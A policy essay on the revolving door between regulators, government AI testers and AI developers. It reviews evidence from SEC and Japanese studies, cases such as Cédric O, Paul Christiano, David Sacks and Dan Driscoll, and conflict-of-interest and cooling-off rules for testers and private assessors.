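Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, seem to behave quite differently. *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) compared the toughness and leniency explanations by following the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 enforcement actions between 1990 and 2007. Roughly a third of the lawyers left for private law firms, according to The New York Times' *Study casts doubt revolving door hurts SEC*. Treasury & Risk's *SEC's revolving door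 poses no great problem* (2012) reported that, in an early version of the study, lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC had tended to be more aggressive. They were more likely to refer cases to the Justice Department or to name chief executives as defendants.

But later evidence from the SEC suggests that the prospect of outside jobs makes regulators more lenient rather than tougher. A 2014 restriction limited the outside jobs open to SEC employees above a certain salary. Lawyers above that salary then stepped up their enforcement, according to an article by economists in ProMarket.

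Both results can be right because they come from different comparisons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the abler lawyers are the ones who eventually leave. With no prospect of an outside job, they would pursue 60% of their cases aggressively, compared with 50% for those who stay, but the hope of a job lowers their figure to 55%. A researcher who compares the two groups still finds the leavers more aggressive, 55% to 50%, mostly because of what kind of person leaves. To see how the prospect of a job affects the leavers, the researcher has to watch what happens when the jobs disappear, when their figure rises from 55% to 60%. This second comparison is more useful to someone drafting a restriction, though a restriction could also drive the abler lawyers away.

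Other studies are just as divided. *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) traced the careers of senior federal regulators and found that those who had moved between government and business enforced more strictly and managed more complex rules. That fits the toughness mechanism, but agencies might also give their hardest rules to people with outside experience. Miller and Curry (2026) found that federal prosecutors who later went into private practice had been more lenient towards corporate defendants than their colleagues were.

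There is less research on sympathy carried over from industry. *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, from the McCombs School of Business, draws on a study of how SEC staff review company filings. The researchers suggest that old professional loyalties can extend beyond direct ties but weaken as staff from industry spend several years in government. An agency whose staff leave after a year or two may therefore get much of their sympathy for industry and lose their expertise just as it becomes most useful.

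### What companies get from former officials

Japan has unusually complete records of where its officials work after they leave. *How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door* (Incerti, 2025) uses the first job of every official who reported one after leaving a ministry between 2009 and 2019. About 6,100 joined businesses, and about 6,300 joined nonprofit or public corporations.

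Incerti matched companies that hired a former official with similar companies that had not, and compared how their government loans changed. Two and three years after the hire, the hiring companies had about 3 billion yen more in government loans than their matches, but the difference had disappeared by the fifth year. The gain came from hiring people who had worked at the finance and economy ministries, which control much of the money. Hires from other ministries had no visible effect. The overall estimate is fragile, because it was no longer statistically significant when Incerti required the companies to match for two years before the hire instead of one.

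Nonprofits with former officials as directors also received more valuable government contracts. Incerti argues that ministries give these nonprofits work partly to create jobs for retiring staff, because the promise of a later job helps ministries recruit people into poorly paid public service. By this argument, the government encourages officials to move into outside jobs as much as companies do.

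American companies also seem to benefit from hiring former regulators. Emery and Faccio (2025) examined the careers of 420,153 senior people at 12,869 companies. After appointing a former regulator, a company was almost twice as likely to win a government contract, according to ProMarket's *New research shows the revolving door costs taxpayers billions* (2025). Emery and Faccio attribute this mainly to the former regulators' knowledge of how agencies work. But the simpler contracts that followed such appointments were more likely to need renegotiation, at the government's expense.

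Loans and contracts are easier to count than changes to the wording of a safety rule, and an official who can speed up a loan may have no influence over a statute. Japan's officials are also mostly generalists, whom companies value for their connections. A developer that hires someone who has tested frontier models for the government gets technical skill as well, and may be hiring mainly for that skill.

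### Why AI testers may be closer to patent examiners

These findings conflict partly because officials face different job markets. A harsh decision may offend one possible employer and impress the rest. Suppose it lowers the official's chance of an offer from the offended company by d, and raises the chance of an offer from each of the other N − 1 companies by g. The expected number of offers goes up if

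(N − 1) × g > d

Suppose, again with invented figures, that d is 10 percentage points and g is 1 point. Toughness then helps an official's career only when there are at least 12 possible employers. With five developers, the official gains four points and loses ten.

An SEC lawyer can apply to many law firms, and a firm that defends companies has little reason to resent a prosecutor who was hard on another firm's client. A patent examiner, by contrast, rules on applications from firms that might later hire them. Government testers of frontier models are in a similar position to patent examiners, because there are few developers and they hire testers directly. Universities, nonprofits and auditors also want to hire testers, which gives them more possible employers, and a developer may welcome a rival's failure on a test. But a strong job market does not by itself prevent leniency, since patent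 examiners were most lenient when firms were hiring, as AI companies are now.

### Counting moves into AI companies

The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that opposes corporate influence on government, had counted 98 former senior Biden administration officials who had gone to AI-related firms by August 3, 2026 (*Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials*, 2026). Its researchers searched for former officials who worked for such firms or sat on their boards, and judged seniority by job title and scope of work.

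Their definition of the industry covers OpenAI and Anthropic, but also chip makers, defense companies, lobbying groups, consultants with AI clients, and venture capital firms that invest prominently in AI start-ups. An official who joined one of these venture capital firms counts the same as one who joined a frontier developer's policy team.

The count also lacks a denominator, the total number of senior officials. A president fills about 4,000 political posts. If everyone in those posts counted as senior, 98 would be about 2.5% of them, but if only 1,000 did, it would be almost 10%. Even the correct percentage would need a comparison, such as the share who went to banks or the share of an earlier administration that went to technology companies. The project accepts that the Trump administration's cuts may have pushed out some people who had planned to stay, but argues that they could have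 found work outside AI.

*What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (Dardari, 2026), a companion article from the same project, calls the revolving door a tool for getting what the industry wants, including weak regulation and profitable contracts. That may be true, but the count can't establish it, because it records where people went and not what any agency did afterwards. Contacts also explain the hires less well than they first appear to, because most of these officials' closest contacts in the executive branch lost power in January 2025, and the lobbying study suggests that such contacts lose value quickly. Companies may have wanted the officials' expertise, or may hope, as the project suspects, that the hires will be useful under the next Democratic administration.

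Brookings, a Washington think tank, started with the officials instead. Its October 2026 study, *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?*, followed 27 former chief AI officers, the people who manage a federal agency's own use of AI. Most of them resumed the kind of career they already had. Starting with officials makes it possible to calculate what share took each path, but the group is so small that one person changes any percentage by almost four points. The study is also weak evidence about regulators, because these officials mostly decided how agencies would use AI, not how developers should behave.

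Neither count covers some of the best-known moves. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) lists several on both sides of the Atlantic. Anthropic made Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, a director in February 2026. Rishi Sunak, whose government founded the British testing institute, has become an adviser to the company. It has also taken on the investor Matt Clifford, who had just stepped down as chair of a British government research agency. No one has identified a safety rule that changed because of any of these moves.

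OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the Army, two months after he resigned from the Pentagon. This is the hire that best fits the idea that companies recruit officials for their contacts, though it concerns government purchasing. Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, describes the hire as part of the company's shift towards defense projects and quotes an academic who saw a possible conflict of interest. If OpenAI wanted Driscoll's contacts, it had good reason to hire him quickly, before they became less useful. But he would also know how the Army buys technology, and that knowledge should stay useful for longer than his contacts.

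### Cédric O and the EU AI Act

To show that someone's move between government and an AI company changed a rule, a critic needs to identify a clause that changed and a person who pushed for the change, and give some reason to think it would not have happened anyway. The case of Cédric O comes closest to meeting these requirements.

Cédric O was France's junior minister for digital affairs until May 2022. The following year he became an adviser to Mistral, a new Paris company that trains language models, and took a stake in it. In June 2023 he helped organize an open letter in which more than 150 European executives warned that the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act would hurt Europe's competitiveness. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct instead of the draft's binding duties.

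A former minister with a financial interest campaigned against the draft, and his former government then took a position that suited his company, as the contacts mechanism predicts. But France wanted a successful AI company of its own and would probably have listened to Mistral's founders whoever advised them. Germany also had its own developer, Aleph Alpha, and took the same position without a former French minister persuading it.

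The three governments also lost the main argument, since the compromise of December 2023 kept binding duties for general-purpose models and added heavier ones for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Mistral benefited from parts of the compromise, because its published models were then far below that threshold and the Act spares smaller open models some of the paperwork. But other companies and many software developers had asked for the same relief. The campaign was clearly an attempt at influence and may have helped shape the French position. Showing that O's contacts were decisive would require records of what French officials thought before and after he spoke to them.

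### Paul Christiano's several roles

Paul Christiano worked on safety research at OpenAI until 2021 and then founded the nonprofit from which METR later separated. He also helped oversee Anthropic as a trustee, stepping down when he joined the US testing institute in 2024. He designed and ran government tests of leading companies' models there. On September 9, 2026, OpenAI appointed him to the board of its nonprofit foundation, according to Financial News.

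He had left CAISI by then but remained a senior technical adviser at a Commerce Department safety office. He agreed to stay out of government work related to OpenAI, including evaluations of its models.

The case for expertise is strong because few people knew as much about testing such models, and the government could hardly have hired someone with his experience who had no ties to the industry. Any sympathy for the industry is harder to judge because he had ties to OpenAI, Anthropic and the nonprofit that assesses both, so his ties didn't all favor the same interests.

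If he had been lenient because he hoped for a job, the center's tests of OpenAI's models would probably have been gentler than its tests of other companies' models. Nobody has produced evidence of this, but outsiders would struggle to find any because the center stopped publishing its reports on particular systems. The center also has no power to make rules, so it could only have favored OpenAI in how it designed tests or described results.

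The new job is also an odd reward for leniency, because Christiano could use it to make OpenAI more careful. He is a director of the foundation, whose safety committee can halt a release. A more practical worry is that he now has a duty to one developer while advising the department that tests its competitors. Staying out of OpenAI's evaluations doesn't fully remove that conflict, because his advice on a test that every developer takes, or on a rival's results, can also affect OpenAI.

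### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired a director for the same center and dismissed them within days. The successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that Fall's departure, confirmed on July 20, left the center without a permanent head. The announcement gave no reason, according to Collins (2026) in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*.

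The dismissal is evidence of how much control the department has over the center, because a director who can lose the job within days has to think about the current employer before any future one. Neither departure is evidence that a company influenced the center, but short tenures do make companies more influential, even without favors. The center negotiates access with developers whose staff may have handled these agreements for years. Its directors leave when they have just begun to understand the agreements, and each replacement has to learn about them from the developers' staff.

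### From a report on SB 53 to jobs under it

The author notes in Carnegie's report on implementing SB 53, which Ziosi co-wrote, list three relevant moves. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a co-author, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen, another co-author, works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports.

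Cuéllar's move matters most for the history of SB 53, because he had also been one of the three leaders of the governor's expert group, whose recommendations the law was meant to follow. The group stressed independent evaluation in its report, but legislators later removed the bill's audit clause to meet the objections of business groups. The experts were therefore stricter on this point than the law, which suggests that Cuéllar wasn't trying to please large developers. He may still have been sympathetic to Anthropic, which also supports outside evaluation. But people who already agree are likely both to write similar proposals and to end up working together.

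Ball's record fits that explanation even better, since Ball had opposed SB 1047 and helped draft the Trump administration's AI plan before joining OpenAI in July 2026. A company that hires someone with well-known views doesn't need to change those views. It gives that person more money, staff and access, which may give the views more influence. Nobody has shown that Ball's or Cuéllar's new job affected the Carnegie report, and according to the notes, both did their work on it before they moved.

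Chen moved in the opposite direction, into government, and his move may help the law more than the other two moves. Someone who has spent months studying how to sort reports of AI incidents could help a disaster agency question a developer's account of the next incident.

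## Setting rules on hiring, conflicts of interest and later jobs

Many of the experts a regulator would like to hire from AI developers still own shares in those companies. If the regulator turns these experts away, its staff will understand frontier models much less well than the companies do. But if it hires them without conditions, some will test products whose success affects their own savings.

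### The pay gap

Pay on the ordinary US federal scale is capped at just under $200,000 a year. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute advertised packages of up to about £145,000 for its most senior researchers, while Anthropic commonly offered research engineers more than $300,000 in salary alone.

Shares widen the gap. OpenAI's pay in shares came to $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If the company had 10,000 employees (an assumption, and probably a high one), the average was

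$2.6 billion ÷ 10,000 = $260,000 per employee per quarter

or just over $1 million a year before salary. A few very large grants pull that average up, but researchers who understand frontier models are probably among the people who get them.

Paying 20 testers $1 million each would cost $20 million a year, twice CAISSI's budget. A levy on developers could easily cover that, and Congress already lets banking and securities regulators pay more than the ordinary government scale. A government may not have to match company salaries, since the British institute recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind without doing so. But people who take a large pay cut for a few years may well want to return to the companies, so a regulator also needs rules for their return.

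| Tool | What it does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Shows colleagues or the public what an official owns | Some privacy; the conflict itself remains |
| Sale of shares | Ends the financial interest | The official gives up future gains |
| Recusal | Keeps the official out of a matter | The regulator loses the expert where it may need one most |
| Waiver | Lets the official work despite an interest | Everything depends on who grants it |
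| Cooling-off period | Delays a move to certain jobs | The official loses pay, or the government pays for idle time |
| Ban on lobbying former colleagues | Makes contacts less valuable | Little, but it leaves advice behind the scenes untouched |
| Secondment | Borrows an expert from another employer | The expert soon leaves, and may favor that employer |
| Higher pay | Makes a later company job less tempting | Public money, or a levy |

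Secondments are safest when the expert comes from a university or nonprofit. An engineer seconded from a developer expects to return to it, so the conflict of interest lasts for the whole secondment.

### Rules in the US, the EU and the UK

| | In office | After leaving | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal staff | Must stay out of matters that affect their own finances, unless they have a waiver or exemption | Permanent ban on contacting the government for someone else about a specific case they worked on; two years for cases they were responsible for in their last year; one year for senior staff contacting their old agency; two years for cabinet-level officials, who also may not contact other top officials | Up to a year in prison, or five years for a willful breach; civil penalties |
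| EU staff | Must report interests that could impair their independence, and may not keep such interests in companies their institution oversees | Must report new jobs for two years; the institution can forbid a job that conflicts with its interests and relates to their last three years' work; senior officials normally may not lobby former colleagues for a year on matters they handled | Disciplinary measures, including cuts to a former official's pension |
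| UK ministers and officials | Must declare interests and avoid conflicts | Must seek clearance for new jobs for up to two years; cabinet ministers and the most senior officials usually wait at least three months, and usually may not lobby the government for two years | Mostly publicity; ministers may have to repay severance pay |

American law has the harshest penalties, but it mostly restricts former officials' contact with the government, not which jobs they can take. The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on former officers, employees, and elected officials* prohibits communications and appearances intended to influence officials. A former government tester could join OpenAI the day after leaving and help it prepare for the government's next test, as long as someone else communicated with the officials.

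The one-year ban also doesn't cover most testers. Apart from a few special categories, it covers only people whose basic pay is at least 86.5% of the second-highest executive rate, or about $197,000 in 2026. Regional supplements don't count toward basic pay, so nobody on the ordinary scale reaches that figure. The permanent and two-year bans cover junior staff, but only on matters that involved specific parties, such as a contract or an investigation. A tester who wrote a general standard for every developer could leave and immediately lobby former colleagues about it.

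The EU can block former officials from taking a job, which matters for the AI Office because many of its specialists are on temporary contracts and will need another employer. In October 2025, the British government abolished the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which could only give advice. The Civil Service Commission took over its work on officials, and the prime minister's independent adviser on standards took over its work on ministers. Former ministers who break the rules can now lose their severance pay, but this gives those with well-paid company jobs little reason to obey.

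### A tester with $3 million in shares

Suppose a researcher leaves a developer but still owns $3 million of its unlisted shares, and CAISSI offers her a post testing that developer's models. If a bad test result cut the company's value by 2%, she would lose $60,000, or nearly four months of government pay.

The U.S. Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* bars her from taking part in such a matter by deciding, recommending, advising or investigating. Writing a test report that officials will use to make a decision could easily count as taking part. Federal regulations exempt small holdings, but only in publicly traded securities. A blind trust wouldn't help at first, because she would know what was in it.

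Selling her shares would end the financial conflict, but holders of unlisted shares can usually sell only when the company allows it, often in a buyback it organizes. The developer would therefore control when she could test its models.

Tax makes the order of events important. If the shares cost her almost nothing, federal tax on the sale could reach

23.8% × $3 million = $714,000

Federal officials can postpone this tax if they sell to meet ethics rules, get a certificate before selling, and put the money into government bonds or diversified funds. She has to be in the job to qualify, so she should join, stay out of affected work, get the certificate, sell, and only then start testing. Even then, federal rules normally keep her out of matters involving her old employer for a year after she left it, unless the agency authorizes the work.

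If she keeps the shares and recuses herself, she can't test the developer's models. She may also have to avoid its closest rivals, since a failed test for one of them could raise the value of her shares. A standard written for five frontier developers would also directly affect the company whose shares she holds. She could study how to measure dangerous capabilities in general, but she could do very little of the testing CAISSI hired her to do.

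With a waiver, she could keep the shares and do some or all of the work. After she fully disclosed the interest, the official who appointed her would have to decide in writing that it was not substantial enough to affect her integrity. That decision would be hard to justify if the shares were most of her savings and the work involved testing the developer itself.

| | Test the developer's models | Test a close rival's models | Write standards for all developers | Research testing methods |
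|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a sale | Yes, after the year or with authorization | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recusal | No | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| Narrow waiver | No | Yes, if a colleague checks the scores | Yes, if others make the final decision | Yes |
| Broad waiver | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The best answer is for her to sell her shares and recuse herself until the sale is complete. If the company won't let her sell, a narrow waiver that expires as soon as she can sell would preserve the use of much of her expertise. A legislature could also require developers to buy back the shares of anyone who takes a government testing post, within 90 days and at a price set by formula, so that a developer couldn't reward a friendly tester with a high price.

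### The waivers for David Sacks

David Sacks advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency while remaining a partner in his venture capital firm, Craft Ventures. He was a special government employee, which meant he could work for the government no more than 130 days in a year and could keep drawing private pay. In September 2025, eight members of Congress wrote to ask him how many days he had worked. They calculated that he would have reached the limit on July 25 if he had worked every business day since the inauguration (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). Craft said he divided his weeks between Washington and California to stay under the limit.

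The White House gave Sacks one waiver for crypto and one for AI. He and Craft sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings. When the AI waiver became public, Axios (2025) reported that he was also selling his stakes in xAI and Meta. The White House said he had sold or was selling "over 99 percent" of the holdings that might raise a concern.

In *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), The New York Times counted 449 remaining investments with ties to AI. The filings classed 438 of them as software or hardware companies, although these companies advertised AI products or services and 41 had AI in their names. Months before the article appeared, the White House had written in one of the waivers that many of the software companies did not yet use AI materially in their core business, but that many probably would.

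Both figures could be accurate, because one is a share of certain holdings and the other is a number of companies. The filings left out the value of the remaining stakes and the dates of the sales, which outsiders would need to judge how much Sacks stood to gain.

The crypto waiver shows the weakness of using percentages alone. Warren's May 2025 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2025) quoted the waiver's reasoning that his remaining private crypto interests were not substantial because they were under 3.8% of his investments. For an investor with $1 billion, 3.8% is $38 million. The researcher's $3 million would fail such a test if it were most of what she owned. Percentages are still useful for judging temptation, since a rich person may care less about each dollar, but a rule should also set a limit in dollars.

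Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a pardon in advance, according to The Public's Radio's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments*. Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars in investments at substantial cost to himself. That is plausible, especially because special government employees don't qualify for the tax deferral that the researcher could use. He also said the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers and found no conflicts. According to Warren's letter, the crypto waiver said only that the White House had consulted the office, and left the decision to the White House. The president had fired the office's director.

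Fortune (2025) reported that Sam Altman was among the technology executives who defended Sacks. Altman heads a company that gains from light regulation, so his praise is weak evidence that Sacks has no conflict of interest, though it doesn't show that he has one.

Sacks helped shape a December 2025 executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws the administration considered onerous. Large developers had lobbied for such a measure. Sacks's investments gave him a reason to want it, but he also believed in a single national rule, and the administration might well have issued the order without him. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who opposed Sacks's policies, said Sacks's judgment troubled him more than the conflicts did.

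The rule can be improved without judging Sacks's motives. An independent office should be able to refuse a waiver, and the published version of the waiver should give a value range for each remaining stake, the dates of sales, and the decisions the official may take part in. By June 2026 Fortune was describing Sacks as the former AI czar, so better rules would now mainly affect his successors.

### Dan Driscoll's move to OpenAI

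Former Army Secretary Dan Driscoll joined OpenAI two months after leaving office. A British cabinet minister would normally have had to wait at least three months. American law let him start at once, but for a year he may not contact his former department on OpenAI's behalf to seek official action. For up to two years, a separate law restricts how the Pentagon's most senior former officials can lobby it.

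His new duties mostly fall outside these limits. OpenAI announced that he would work with governments and other institutions, particularly those of US allies, and help its own teams understand what national security bodies need. The one-year ban doesn't stop him from advising colleagues, meeting a foreign defense ministry or discussing an AI safety requirement with the Commerce Department.

Driscoll had pushed the Army to buy commercial software instead of commissioning its own, according to Rogelberg. That policy probably helps companies like OpenAI, but the permanent ban doesn't cover it because it isn't a case with specific parties. It also helps hundreds of other suppliers, and there is no evidence that he adopted it to please a future employer. He reportedly left after clashes with Pentagon head Pete Hegseth, so his contacts at the top of the department may be less useful than one would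 expect from his old title.

The date when he and OpenAI began talking matters more than the two-month gap. The government summary *18 U.S.C. § 208* explains that the conflict law requires an official to stay out of matters that affect a company with which he is negotiating for a job. If the talks began after he resigned, the law did not require him to stay out of anything. Senior officials must already notify their ethics office within three business days of starting such talks. Publishing the start date once the official takes the job would require almost no effort and would let outsiders compare it with the dates of the official's last decisions.

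### Do strict rules drive experts away?

The objection to strict rules is that a regulator whose staff have no conflicts of interest but little experience may depend even more on the developers. Congress responded to this concern by letting the Office of Government Ethics lift the one-year ban for some posts if the ban would make it unduly hard to hire qualified people and lifting it would not create a risk of undue influence.

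Some of the best evidence comes from that ban's salary threshold. The economists Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao found an unusual number of salaries just below it in federal payroll records. They estimated that in the agencies most exposed to high-paying industries, about a third of regulators gave up around 5% of their potential pay to avoid the restriction. These regulators valued their freedom to use government contacts later, but stayed in government. The ban therefore seems to be a real but modest burden.

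Restrictions on later jobs can also change regulators' decisions, as they did for the SEC lawyers who enforced more strictly after the 2014 limit. But payroll records leave out experts who never applied, and evidence from lawyers and economists may not carry over to machine learning researchers. Companies want these researchers mainly for technical skill, so few should turn down a job at a regulator over a ban on later lobbying, though many could if the ban covered working for any developer.

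If a tester gave up $1 million in company pay during an unpaid year, the loss would exceed five years of a $190,000 government salary. A university or nonprofit job would reduce it, but not by much. The government could instead continue her salary while she waited. If four testers left each year, that would cost

4 × $190,000 = $760,000

or 7.6% of CAISSI's budget. Six months would cost half as much and might be enough for test questions and knowledge of rivals' models to become less useful. The rule could also apply only to developers whose models the tester had examined in the previous year, although with so few developers that might still mean most of them.

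Job security matters to applicants as well. Few people will sell $3 million in shares for a post they could lose within days, as CAISI's director did in April 2026. A fixed term with protection against arbitrary dismissal might attract more experts than looser ethics rules would.

### Assessors who join the companies they assessed

Private assessors, such as the METR staff working inside Anthropic, raise the same problem, but the federal laws on officials do not cover them. An assessor who hopes to work for the company may soften a finding, and one who joins a competitor brings detailed knowledge of the company's secret systems.

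The first rules can copy those for officials. Assessors should sell any shares in the company, report job talks with it as soon as they begin, and stop working on the assessment while the talks continue. If an assessor joins the company within a year of a published review, the assessment organization should add a note to the review and have someone else recheck the assessor's part.

A waiting period is harder to arrange by contract. METR is based in Berkeley, and most agreements that stop people from taking a job are unenforceable under California law. A developer's promise not to hire an assessor's staff could also raise antitrust questions. Legislators would therefore have to write the restriction into a statute, and they could put the duty on the developer, which is easier to fine than a former assessor.

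A rule from financial auditing would work badly for AI assessment. Under American law, an accounting firm can't audit a public company for a year if one of the company's top finance executives recently worked on its audit while employed by the firm. This gives the firm a reason to care where its staff go. With only two or three qualified AI assessors, a developer could use the same rule to get rid of one that criticizes it by hiring a member of that assessor's team. It would be safer to let the assessor continue, bar the new employee from dealing with former colleagues for a year, and make the developer pay for a second assessor to check the next review.
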